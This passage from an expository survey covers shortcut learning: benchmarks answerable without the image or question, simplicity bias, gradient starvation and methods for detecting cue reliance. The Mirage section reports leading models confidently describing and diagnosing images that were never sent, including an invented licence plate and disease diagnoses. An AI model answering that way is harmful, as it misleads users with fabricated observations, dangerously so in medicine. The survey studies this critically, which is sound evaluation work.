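Without the picture, the model scored almost ten points higher than people. It had trained on the benchmark's own questions and answers, while people could rely only on common sense. People may also have lost marks by wording their answers differently from the ten workers, but that can't fully explain the gap, because it was just as large on yes-or-no questions. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) found the same pattern on DAQUAR, a smaller benchmark. Its model scored 17.15% from the question alone and 19.43% with the picture, while people without the picture scored 7.86%.

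*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) describes some of the patterns the model could learn. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" was the right answer to 39% of those that began "How many". Workers saw the picture while writing the questions, so they tended to ask whether there was a clock tower only when there was one. Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was correct 87% of the time. As with the hypotheses in SNLI, the cues came from how people wrote the items.

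### Two pictures for every question

Making each answer equally common across the whole benchmark would not have solved this. Even if half of all answers were "yes" and half "no", the answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" could still be "yes" 98% of the time. Goyal and colleagues needed to make the answer uncertain for someone who knew the question, so they looked for a second picture for each one. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had done this with clip-art scenes, which workers could edit until the answer changed. Since nobody could easily edit photographs that way, Goyal and colleagues searched for suitable ones:

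1. A program found the 24 photographs most similar to the original.
2. A worker picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer.
3. Ten other workers answered the question for the new photograph.

A model that receives only the question must give the same answer for both photographs, so it can be right about only one of them. But workers found no suitable second photograph for 22% of the questions, often because the question was one like "What color is the banana?" In about 9% of cases, the second photograph turned out to have the same answer as the first. If each answer is scored as either right or wrong, these exceptions raise the highest possible score for a question-only model from 50% to roughly 60%.

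Goyal and colleagues then tested existing models, including MCB, the winner of the benchmark's 2016 competition.

| | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the balanced version | Trained and tested on the balanced version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2 | 41.4 | 43.0 |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1 | 50.3 | 54.6 |
| MCB | 60.4 | 54.2 | 59.1 |

Models trained on the original data lost 6 or 7 points on the balanced test. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the models had been exploiting the wording of the questions. The balanced test is also harder because its paired photographs look alike. But the question-only model, which doesn't use the photographs, lost just as much, so the loss of the cues in the wording probably explains most of the drop.

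Balancing the data made the picture more useful. MCB's lead over the question-only model grew from 12 points to 16 when both models were trained and tested on the balanced data. But balancing did not force models to use the picture every time. After training on the balanced data, HieCoAtt still gave the same answer to both photographs in 49.4% of pairs, down from 59.9%. It answered both correctly in only 17.7% of pairs, although it scored 54.6% on single items. *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019) found that some answers remained much more common than others for particular question types, and that models still relied on this.

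### Exam questions that need no picture

The models of 2015 and 2016 learned these patterns from the benchmark's training questions. Large vision-language models, which combine a language model with a network that processes images, are usually tested on a benchmark without being trained on it, so they have had no chance to learn that its most common numerical answer is 2. They can still use cues, because a model can learn from other data that a cue predicts an answer.

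General knowledge is often enough to answer a question without its image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) describes one question with a picture that asks for the capital of Nebraska and another that asks for the shape of "the round dirt circle". *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a question about a cartoon of the Grange, an American farmers' organisation. The question asks which group supported the Grange most strongly, and Llama-3, a language model that can't process images, correctly chose "Western farmers".

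The options can also reveal what the picture must show. In another of Yue and colleagues' examples, students have to label the five stages of a viral infection in a diagram, and each option lists the stages in a different order. Llama-3's response included a note that it had no picture, then gave the option with the standard biological order. Textbook diagrams usually show the standard case, so a model trained on many textbooks can do well by choosing the option that matches it.

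Questions that could be answered without the image were common in the benchmarks of the time. Eight language models were tested on six benchmarks with the images removed. In ScienceQA, a set of science questions, 57.2% of the questions were answered correctly by at least six of the models, as were 46.2% in AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. Luck can't explain this, because if eight models guessed independently among four options, six or more would be right on only about 0.4% of questions.

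Contamination is another possible source of right answers. Sphinx-X-MoE, a vision-language model, scored 43.6% without images on MMMU, a collection of college-level questions. Mixtral, the language model it is built on, scored 25.7%. *Are We on the Right Way* treats such gains as evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the image training. But Mixtral scored 35.1% when it was first given two worked examples, which made models less likely to refuse and more likely to answer in the right format. Using that score cuts the apparent gain by more than half, from 17.9 to 8.5 percentage points.

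The same problem affects the measure of leakage that the study proposes:

leakage = max(0, score without pictures − score of the underlying language model)

Monkey-Chat has the highest leakage on the study's own benchmark, at 17.6 points. It scored 24.8% without the images, almost exactly chance. Its underlying language model scored only 7.2%, presumably because it often gave no usable answer. The formula counts a change from not answering to guessing as leakage.

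### Two benchmarks built to require the picture

The new benchmark, MMStar, started with 22,401 questions from six existing ones. Removing every question that more than two of the eight language models could answer from the text left 11,607. Three experts then chose 1,500 that seemed to require the picture. None of the 22 language models tested on these did much better than chance, which was 24.6%. The smallest model scored highest, at 26.4%, probably because it refused to answer least often. The 22 included the eight models used for filtering, whose low scores were partly guaranteed by that filtering, but the other 14 also scored near or below chance.

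Yue and colleagues made MMMU-Pro from MMMU in three steps:

1. Four language models answered each question ten times without the picture. If at least three of the four were right more than five times, the question was removed.
2. Experts, with help from language models, increased the usual number of options from four to ten. They also dropped 70 questions that had no clear connection to their picture, leaving 1,730.
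3. For a second version of the test, people photographed or took screenshots of each question on a screen, so that a model had to read the text from an image.

GPT-4o had scored 69.1% on MMMU. It scored 64.7% on the filtered questions with their original options, 54.0% with up to ten options and 49.7% on the photographed version. Yue and colleagues suggest that adding options made guessing less effective and forced models to engage more deeply with the content. Some of the drop follows from arithmetic alone. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, with a probability *c* of guessing correctly. Its accuracy is then

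accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*

Random choice scores 24.9% with the original options and 12.8% with the longer lists. For GPT-4o's score of 64.7%, *k* is 0.53, so with the same ability it should score about 59% on the longer lists. The lower chance of guessing correctly therefore accounts for a little over half of the drop. The rest could come from weaker cues in the options or from new wrong answers that are harder to rule out.

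The photographed version tests whether a model can read text in an image, but it doesn't make the diagram or cartoon any more necessary for answering the question. A model that reads the Grange question from a screenshot can still answer it from knowledge of history. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that subtle statistical shortcuts may remain in their benchmark.

### Describing pictures that were never sent

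In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested MMMU-Pro and five other benchmarks on leading models from 2025. They first sent models 200 questions about pictures without the pictures. On average, the models answered over 60% of the time as though the picture were there, without expressing doubt. Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini-3-Pro replied "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 said kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 said heart muscle.

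They also asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, using a prompt that falsely said an image was attached. The model tended to diagnose disease, including heart attacks and skin cancer. This matters outside benchmarks because an upload can fail without the user noticing.

For the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues ran Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 twice, once with the pictures or video frames and once without. They used the same prompts both times, so the prompts still told the models to answer from the image. Two of the benchmarks, Video-MME and Video-MMMU, contain videos. The other three are medical or biological: VQA-RAD on medical scans, MicroVQA on microscope images and MedXpertQA-MM on expert-level medicine. The researchers define a mirage score as

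mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Without images, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average across the six benchmarks. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99% and tended to be highest for the medical benchmarks. For every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that images added.

These figures include answers that a model would get right by guessing. VQA-RAD's 430 test questions are yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 80% with the scans and flipped a coin without them would have a mirage score of 62.5%, even if the questions contained no cues at all. Subtracting the chance level *c* from both accuracies gives the ratio between the shares that the model knew in the two conditions:

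corrected ratio = (accuracy without images − *c*) / (accuracy with images − *c*)

Asadi and colleagues give exact counts for three models on three benchmarks, so both ratios can be calculated. The table uses a chance level of 20% for MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, which have five options, and Yue and colleagues' figure of 12.8% for MMMU-Pro. Asadi and colleagues describe MMMU-Pro as having four options. If they used a four-option version, the corrected ratios would be lower.

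| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
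| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.47 |

The correction for guessing lowers the average of the nine ratios from 0.63 to 0.51. It may be too large for a model that sometimes declines to answer, since such a model gains less from guessing than the formula assumes. The models still answered far more questions correctly than they would have by chance, so the central finding holds, though the effect is smaller.

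The counts from the filtering experiment weaken the claim that the images contributed less than the text for every combination of model and benchmark. Gemini-3-Pro gained 39.9 points from the images on MedXpertQA-MM and 36.7 on MicroVQA, in both cases more than it scored without them. However, the counts may come from a separate run.

A high score without images also doesn't show that a model ignores them when it has them. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model used the image, so it compares the model's answers with and without the image as an indirect sign. Some medical questions include a description of the patient that may be enough for a diagnosis, and a doctor might answer many of those without the scan. In 2015, Agrawal and colleagues measured how well people answered questions without the picture, and the same comparison would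 be useful for medical questions.

### Telling the model to guess

On three of the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three. On MMMU-Pro, the instruction lowered accuracy in 23 of the 30 subjects and raised it in 5. They suggest that a model can use hidden patterns in the benchmark when it answers as if there were an image, but doesn't use them when told to guess.

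The model may have learned patterns specific to the benchmark, and there is some further evidence for this. Mentioning the benchmark's name raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which suggests that it had learned something about those datasets. But there is a simpler explanation that doesn't require such patterns. A model that imagines the picture will probably imagine a typical one, and exam questions often use typical pictures. Telling the model that the picture is missing may discourage it from assuming a typical one. The experiment with that instruction covered only one model and one wording, so it can't separate these explanations.

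Either way, if telling a model to guess makes it answer less accurately, benchmark makers who use this check to remove guessable questions will miss some that contain cues. An overly strict definition of an answerable question has the same effect. *MemLens* (2026), a test of memory for conversations that include images, used a language model to reject questions answerable from the text alone. It instructed the model to count a question as unanswerable if the text didn't contain the answer explicitly, even if an educated guess was possible, so questions with guessable answers could remain in the benchmark.

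### A small model that outscored radiologists

ReXVQA is a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the benchmark's training questions with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test, it outscored every leading vision-language model they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its written explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

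This result differs from the other scores without images because the small model, unlike the radiologists, had trained on questions from the same source as the test. The small model is comparable to the hypothesis-only classifiers that learned the habits of SNLI's writers. Its score shows that ReXVQA's text contains strong cues and that a model can beat radiologists on the benchmark without reading X-rays. It doesn't show that the large models had found those cues. They scored lower than the small model, so they were at least not using the cues as effectively.

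*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends this kind of training as a check before release. The designers divide the test questions into several parts, train a model on the text of all but one, test it on the remaining part, and repeat this for each part. The method can find patterns that a model not trained on the test questions would miss. It measures how much a model could exploit such patterns if trained to, which may be much more than current models do.

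### How many questions a filter removes by luck

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean for comparing models on visual ability alone. They run every model in the comparison without images, remove each question that at least one model gets right, and then score all the models with images on the remaining questions. With GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, the filter removed 74.3% of the questions in MedXpertQA-MM, 75.3% in MMMU-Pro and 77.0% in MicroVQA.

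Many of those questions would have gone anyway. On a five-option test, a random guesser gets a given question wrong with a probability of 0.8. The chance that at least one of three independent guessers gets it right is

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

Three guessers would therefore remove about 49% of the questions in a benchmark with no cues, and ten would remove 89%. Asadi and colleagues caution that high removal rates don't necessarily mean a benchmark is poor, but they attribute the rates to leaked questions, hidden statistics and similar causes rather than to luck.

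*MMGist* (2026) reduces this problem with a stricter rule. It pooled questions from 18 benchmarks and averaged five models' accuracy on each question without the image. It then removed questions with an average above 50%, or above 80% if they had only two possible answers. This still removed 40.7% of the pool.

Without images, none of the three models had correctly answered any of the MMMU-Pro questions that remained after B-Clean. With images, they got between 67% and 73% of them right, so they must have been using the images. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, they scored between 15% and 23% with images, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The models may have had little ability to interpret microscope images, or the remaining questions may be unusually hard or mislabelled.

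The filter also makes low scores more likely, because it keeps only questions that each model answered wrongly without the image. A model that repeated those answers would score zero, and one that guessed again at random would score 20%. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is therefore compatible with some real use of the images. The Hard part of SNLI has a similar bias, because it contained the questions that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong.

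Asadi and colleagues note that filtering changed the ranking of the models on two of the three benchmarks. Gemini-3-Pro stayed first on all three. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on MMMU-Pro, where they ended up about five questions apart, and on MedXpertQA-MM, where they ended up about ten apart. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

### Choosing an answer without the question

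Text-only tests have the same weakness. QuALITY asks multiple-choice questions about long articles. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) ran three recent language models on the questions without the articles and filtered out the 49.7% that at least two models answered correctly. Random guessing among the four options would remove 15.6%. All three models were right on 28.8% of the questions, compared with 1.6% expected by chance. The same filter flagged 64.4% of RACE, a collection of English exam questions.

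Some models can also choose the correct answer without seeing the question. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) cites work on this by Balepur and colleagues (2024) and Chandak and colleagues (2025). Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on answer options without their questions. It then scored 83% on the current version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether language models repeat common falsehoods and gives two options per question.

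A model can sometimes answer from the options alone without using a shortcut. TruthfulQA's options are statements about the world, so a model that knows which one is true may not need the question. Since recognising true statements is close to what the benchmark is meant to measure, the 83% probably reflects both knowledge and cues in the wording.

Namjoo and colleagues separated the two by using a simple statistical classifier that had no knowledge of the world. It received only six features of each answer: its number of negative words, whether it began with one, how often it used hedging words, its length, its average word length, and how varied its words were. The classifier correctly labeled 68.9% of the answers as true or false, where guessing gives 50%. Without the count of negative words, accuracy fell to 62.5%. The questions are about popular misconceptions, so the true answer is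 often a denial.

The original TruthfulQA, which offered several options per question, had a different weakness. According to Namjoo and colleagues, Turner and Kurzeja showed in 2025 that a small classifier could score close to the best models without being given the question. It did this by finding the odd one out and eliminating options that paraphrased each other. The benchmark's makers then introduced the two-option version, which removed those cues but left the imbalance in negative words.

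Namjoo and colleagues' classifier learned from TruthfulQA's labels, so its score doesn't show that a language model not trained on those labels uses negation the same way. Such a model could still have learned a similar pattern elsewhere, such as from fact-checking articles, where a denial often follows a popular claim. Looking for the odd one out requires even less prior learning, since a model can do it with any list of options, as students do in exams.

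Other tests have stronger surface cues. In HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can recognise made-up answers, the false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. The six features give an AUC of 0.973 there, compared with 0.715 on TruthfulQA. A later benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval QA with their original labels, so those items have the same cue.

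To repair TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly removed the pair of answers that most strengthened the link between the six features they measured and the labels, then restored any pairs they could without exceeding a set limit. This left 476 of the 790 pairs and lowered the AUC to 0.528, close to chance. The smaller version is balanced only on those features, so a language model trained on the options could still find other differences between the true and false answers.

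## Why training settles on the easier cue

A cue's presence in the data does not explain why a model learns it. In the star-and-moon pictures, shape and location predicted the label equally well, but the network learned location. In some experiments, networks even learn a cue that is right less often than the intended rule. Much of the explanation is how training changes a network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its answers.

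For each training item, the network assigns a probability to every label. A loss function turns the probability of the right label into a penalty, called the loss, which is close to zero when that probability is close to one. Gradient descent repeatedly changes all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the average loss. An item that the network already labels correctly with confidence therefore has almost no influence on the next change, even if the network does so for the wrong reason.

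### An easy feature and a faint one

Suppose that each item has a label *y*, either +1 or −1, and two features. The easy feature equals *y* on 90% of items and −*y* on the other 10%, the exceptions. The hard feature is right every time, but it is faint, with a value of only 0.1*y*. Faintness stands in here for anything that makes a feature difficult to extract, such as needing several steps of computation. A logistic model calculates

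score = *u* × easy feature + *v* × hard feature

and answers +1 if the score is positive. Both weights start at zero. Let *m* be *y* times the score, which is positive when the model is right. On ordinary items *m* = *u* + 0.1*v*, and on exceptions *m* = −*u* + 0.1*v*. With the usual loss, log(1 + e^(−*m*)), each item pushes on the weights with a strength of

*g* = 1 / (1 + e^*m*)

This is 0.5 at the start. It falls towards 0 as the model becomes confidently right about an item and rises towards 1 as it becomes confidently wrong. The average pushes on the two weights are

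push on *u* = 0.9 *g*(ordinary) − 0.1 *g*(exception)

push on *v* = 0.1 × [0.9 *g*(ordinary) + 0.1 *g*(exception)]

| | Start | Easy weight levels off | Exceptions about to come right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights *u* and *v* | 0 and 0 | 2.2 and about 0 | 1.4 and 14.2 |
| *g* for an ordinary item | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| *g* for an exception | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Push on *v* from ordinary items | 0.045 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
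| Push on *v* from exceptions | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Total push on *v* | 0.050 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Total push on *u* | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

If each step adds the full push to the weights, the model gets 90% of the items right after one step. The ordinary items then have much less influence on the weights, even though the model could still have learned the hard feature from them. Each exception pushes harder than before, but there are too few exceptions to compensate, so the model needs about 1,000 steps to get them right. Without the easy feature, it would have needed only one step, because any positive *v* would give the right answer on every item.

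With enough training, a linear model like the one in this example approaches the classifier with the widest margin, meaning the largest distance between the boundary and the nearest items. Here that classifier uses only the hard feature, so the calculation explains only why the model is slow to rely on that feature. However, *v* has to grow to about 14 before the model classifies the exceptions correctly, and stopping training early or penalizing large weights can prevent it from growing that far.

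### Networks that ignore the better feature

Networks with hidden layers can neglect the hard feature even without such a penalty. Training tends to find simple rules. Researchers call this simplicity bias, and had mostly seen it as a reason why large networks do well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) looked for its harmful effects in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that classifies as well as the feature allows. One piece is enough if high values mean one class and low values the other. They also built features in which the two classes alternate in five or seven bands, which need four or six pieces.

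Researchers tested which features a trained network used by shuffling one feature's values among the test items, so that it no longer had anything to do with the label. On data with one simple feature and many banded ones, where every feature predicted the label perfectly on its own, shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the banded features together did not change accuracy, even when there were 249 of them.

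In the experiment closest to the logistic example, a network could reach only 95% accuracy using the simple feature, but 100% using any one of the seven-band features. Six networks of different sizes scored between 94% and 95% on test items and fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the simple feature. The same networks reached 100% when the simple feature was missing from the data, so they could learn the harder ones. When it was present, their training accuracy was between 98% and almost 100%, well above what the simple feature allows. They had probably memorised many of the exceptions, which lowers the loss on those items without teaching the networks the rule that explains them.

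Shah and colleagues found the same neglect with images that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class had a zero above a car, and the other had a one above a truck. Several standard image networks classified these perfectly from the digit, and their predictions did not depend on the photograph, although one of the networks could distinguish the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks did not help, because they all used the simple feature.

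These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that the misleading features behind real shortcuts tend to be the simple ones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) offer some support from photographs in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They define simplicity bias as dependence on a small number of directions in the input, and found it in networks trained on Imagenette, a small set of ImageNet classes, and on a set of pictures of land birds and waterbirds. They also trained a series of networks, each on features that the earlier ones had not used. Together these networks handled random noise much better, which shows that the data contained other learnable features that the first network had neglected.

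Counting straight pieces works for designed features but is hard to do for grass or fur. Which cues are easy also depends on the learner. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to the "principle of least effort" in linguistics, by which speakers shorten "airplane" to "plane". They note that the effort a sound requires depends on the anatomy of the mouth and on what the speaker has said before. For a network, they say, ease depends on the architecture, the training data, the loss and the method of optimisation. Calling a cue easy because a network learned it would be circular, so Shah and colleagues fix the definition before training. They also cite work that measures ease independently, by how well a feature can be read from an untrained network's activity.

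### How one feature starves another

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, gave the name "gradient starvation" to the loss of signal seen in the logistic example. They studied a class in which every item has one feature and only a fraction λ also has a second. Neither feature occurs outside the class, so both are completely reliable. If training stops when the network gives probability 1 − δ to items with only the common feature, its probability for an item with only the rarer one is at most

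1 / (1 + [δ/(1 − δ)]^λ)

For λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, the network's confidence is 99.99% on the common feature and at most 72% on the rarer one. The proof requires strong assumptions about the data and the starting weights, but Tachet des Combes and colleagues also ran a test on photographs of cats and dogs, in which they brightened the dogs and darkened the cats. A network trained on these pictures classified new altered ones perfectly but unaltered ones with only 43.2% accuracy, even though whiskers and ears had been visible throughout training.

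Animals can behave similarly. Geirhos and colleagues mention the blocking effect, in which an animal that has learned to expect food after a flash of light sometimes fails to learn that a second signal predicts the food equally well.

In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues turned the idea into a general definition. Let *s*₁ be the strength of one feature in the data and *z*₂ the trained network's response to another. The first starves the second if

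d*z*₂ / d(*s*₁²) < 0

so that making one feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the other. They proved that this happens when the features differ in strength and the network's learning of one is coupled to its learning of the other. The proof covers two features and very wide networks, whose behaviour is close to linear.

Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. This discourages extreme confidence, so items the network already gets right continue to provide some signal. They tested it on telling blond hair from dark in celebrity photographs, where only 0.85% of the training pictures showed blond men. Ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy overall but 40.4% on blond men, the worst group. The new penalty lowered overall accuracy to 91.6% but raised accuracy on the worst group to 83.2%. For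 this test they used a variant of the penalty with four settings to tune, so the gain may be harder to reproduce when nobody knows which group to watch.

In another of their experiments, a network had to separate coloured digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour agreed with the label on 80% to 90% of the training items, while wrong labels limited the accuracy of any rule based on shape to 75%. At test time colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time, and an ordinarily trained network scored 23.7%. Starvation may have contributed, but a learner with no preference for easy features would also have used colour, because it was the better predictor in training. Spectral decoupling raised the score to 68.4%, though the researchers acknowledge that they chose its settings using the test conditions.

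Pezeshki and colleagues also point out that starvation can be useful. When the strongest feature remains reliable, ignoring the weaker ones keeps the network from fitting chance patterns in the training set. They borrow a thought experiment about a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. A network trained on the book could learn to follow the arrows and would then have little left to learn from. They see no harm in learning about the arrows, as long as the network also learns chess.

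### Equal scores and different rules

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish two situations that can look alike in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Sometimes a model needs the misleading cue to get the best possible test score, as with the coloured digits. Their example is skin photographs on which doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious spots. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, so a model that ignored them would have scored lower. In other cases, many rules score equally well on the test. The training procedure is then underspecified, and arbitrary details such as the random starting weights can determine which rule it produces.

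In a standard model of epidemics, for example, cases at first grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and when β = 0.7 and *D* = 2, so early case counts fit both pairs of values equally well. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first epidemic and less than 5% in the second.

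D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real genetic data. Many genetic variants tend to occur together, so researchers group them and keep one from each group. The team built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that differed in which variants they kept. All performed about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, but their performance varied much more on participants classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so choosing the best predictor for British participants was little help in finding one that worked for non-British participants.

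Fifty ResNet-50 networks, trained identically except for the random seed, all scored within a fraction of a point of 75.9% on ImageNet. Across studies of images, language and medical records, models with nearly equal test scores differed on stress tests, which target a particular behaviour, and some had learned different shortcuts.

Simplicity bias should lead training to the same cue every time when one cue is much simpler than the rest. Shah and colleagues created this situation in their experiments and found that different architectures learned the same feature. When several rules are about equally easy, chance has more influence on which one a model learns. A developer who trains one model and measures one score can't tell which situation applies, but training several copies and comparing them on a stress test would give some indication.

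### When is a predictive word spurious?

All these accounts assume that the intended feature is known. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue for a general rule for language: no single word in a test of language understanding should reveal anything about the label, because meaning comes from how words combine. "Amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. They call a task a competency problem if, for every single feature *x*ᵢ, all labels are equally probable given *x*ᵢ, and they count every departure from this as spurious.

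They also show why large datasets are bound to depart from it. Suppose that a word is equally common with two labels, but writers discard a fraction *r* of the items that pair it with the negative one. Among the items that remain, the probability of the positive label given the word is

*p* = 1 / (2 − *r*)

If writers discard half of these items, *p* is 2/3. Collecting more data in the same way leaves *p* unchanged and makes the imbalance easier to detect. To detect it, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test of proportions:

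*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √[*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*]

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs, *p̂* is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and *p*₀ is the share expected if the word is unrelated to the label, which is 1/3 in SNLI. Because they tested about 28,000 words, they required evidence equivalent to a *z* of about 5.

The results differ from those of pointwise mutual information, which depends only on *p̂* when the labels are balanced. The test picks out a word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% of them in contradictions, because its *z* is 5.7, but not a word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, because its *z* is only 3.2. In SNLI the test picked out common words such as "for" and "to", which occur disproportionately in neutral examples, probably because workers used them to add purposes to their neutral hypotheses.

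A statistically detectable imbalance may still be too small to matter, so Gardner and colleagues checked whether models responded to words with such imbalances. They took a model trained on SNLI and gave it single words as input. The model's probability for a label was higher for the 50 words with the highest *z* for that label than for the 50 with the lowest, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They note that a model may treat a word differently in a full sentence.

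Eisenstein (2022) and Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) disputed the rule, arguing that some single-feature correlations are part of the task. Gardner and colleagues' own data contain an example. Another task they examined is deciding whether a phrase belongs with the verb or the noun before it, as in eating spaghetti "with forks" or "with meatballs". A phrase that begins with "of" almost never belongs with the verb "have", so that pair of words nearly settles the answer. Gardner and colleagues say in a footnote that such pairs are not artifacts, though the statistical test flags them too.

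TruthfulQA presents the same difficulty, since a denial is often the right reply to a popular misconception. Namjoo and colleagues still want the imbalance in negative words removed, because the wording of answers in a general test of truthfulness should not reveal so much about which ones are correct.

The rule works better as a requirement for tests than as a definition of "spurious". Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on "amazing" is sensible if the aim is to sort ordinary reviews accurately. It becomes a shortcut when a model also labels a review favourable because it contains "it is amazing that anyone finished this film". A test of understanding needs reviews like that one, and balancing "amazing" across labels is a way to ensure they are included. Balancing single words is not enough, however, because word pairs can also predict the label, as "tall human" did almost every time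 in SNLI. Gardner and colleagues admit that their choice of what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary.

### Larger and better-trained models

Making a model larger does not by itself remove its preference for easy cues, and can make the problem worse. The networks that Shah and colleagues tested ignored the banded features at every size, and their proof for networks with one hidden layer covers very wide ones. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites a finding by Sagawa and colleagues that larger models relied more on misleading features when these carried more signal than the intended ones. It also reports that simplicity bias can do harm even when there is no obvious shortcut and the groups are balanced, because a model may do worse on a group whose examples are more complex for it.

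Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large general collection of data, could help by making the intended feature easier to use. In the logistic example, suppose pretraining has made the hard feature as strong as the easy one. With the same training rule, the first step then gives the easy feature a weight of 0.4 and the hard feature a weight of 0.5, and the model gets every item right, including the exceptions.

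Some results from natural language inference fit this explanation. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining than BERT, relied on fewer of the suspect features in MultiNLI. But the two models differ in more than the amount of pretraining, and RoBERTa still did worse on SNLI items with misleading cues than on those with helpful ones. D'Amour and colleagues also found underspecification in image models pretrained on about 300 million pictures.

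Pretraining also does little to prevent shortcut learning if later training data contain a cue with no exceptions. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, almost stopped recognising insufficient evidence after Qiu and colleagues trained it on data in which a placeholder revealed the label. Every training item with insufficient evidence contained the placeholder, so none of these items could teach the model to judge the evidence instead.

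The evidence on reasoning training is less direct. In *Lost in the Noise*, longer reasoning did not reliably lead models away from misleading passages. Rewarding only correct answers also has the weakness of the logistic example, because an answer reached through a cue earns the same reward as one reached by the intended reasoning. Researchers could test whether reasoning training weakens the preference for the easier cue by training the same model with and without written reasoning on data with a planted cue that is right 90% of the time, then comparing the two versions on the examples where the cue is wrong.

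## How to tell whether a model uses a cue

A partial-input baseline is a separate model from the one that researchers want to judge. When the baseline scores well, part of each item must contain cues, but a model trained on whole items may not depend on them. When it scores near chance, the whole items may still contain cues that the baseline cannot see. This gives four combinations:

| | The model relies on a cue | The model does not |
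|---|---|---|
| Partial-input score well above chance | The benchmark score is probably inflated | The dataset has a fault, but the score may be fair |
| Partial-input score near chance | The cue lies in how the parts relate, such as shared words | The score is free of this problem |

The baseline only shows which row a dataset belongs to. Finding the column requires testing the model itself, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) lists several ways to do this. Researchers can score the model on new items in which the cue no longer predicts the right answer, or on items by writers whose work was not in its training data. They can also move a cue within an item without changing the right answer, so that any change in the model's response must come from the cue.

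### Sentences made from the same words

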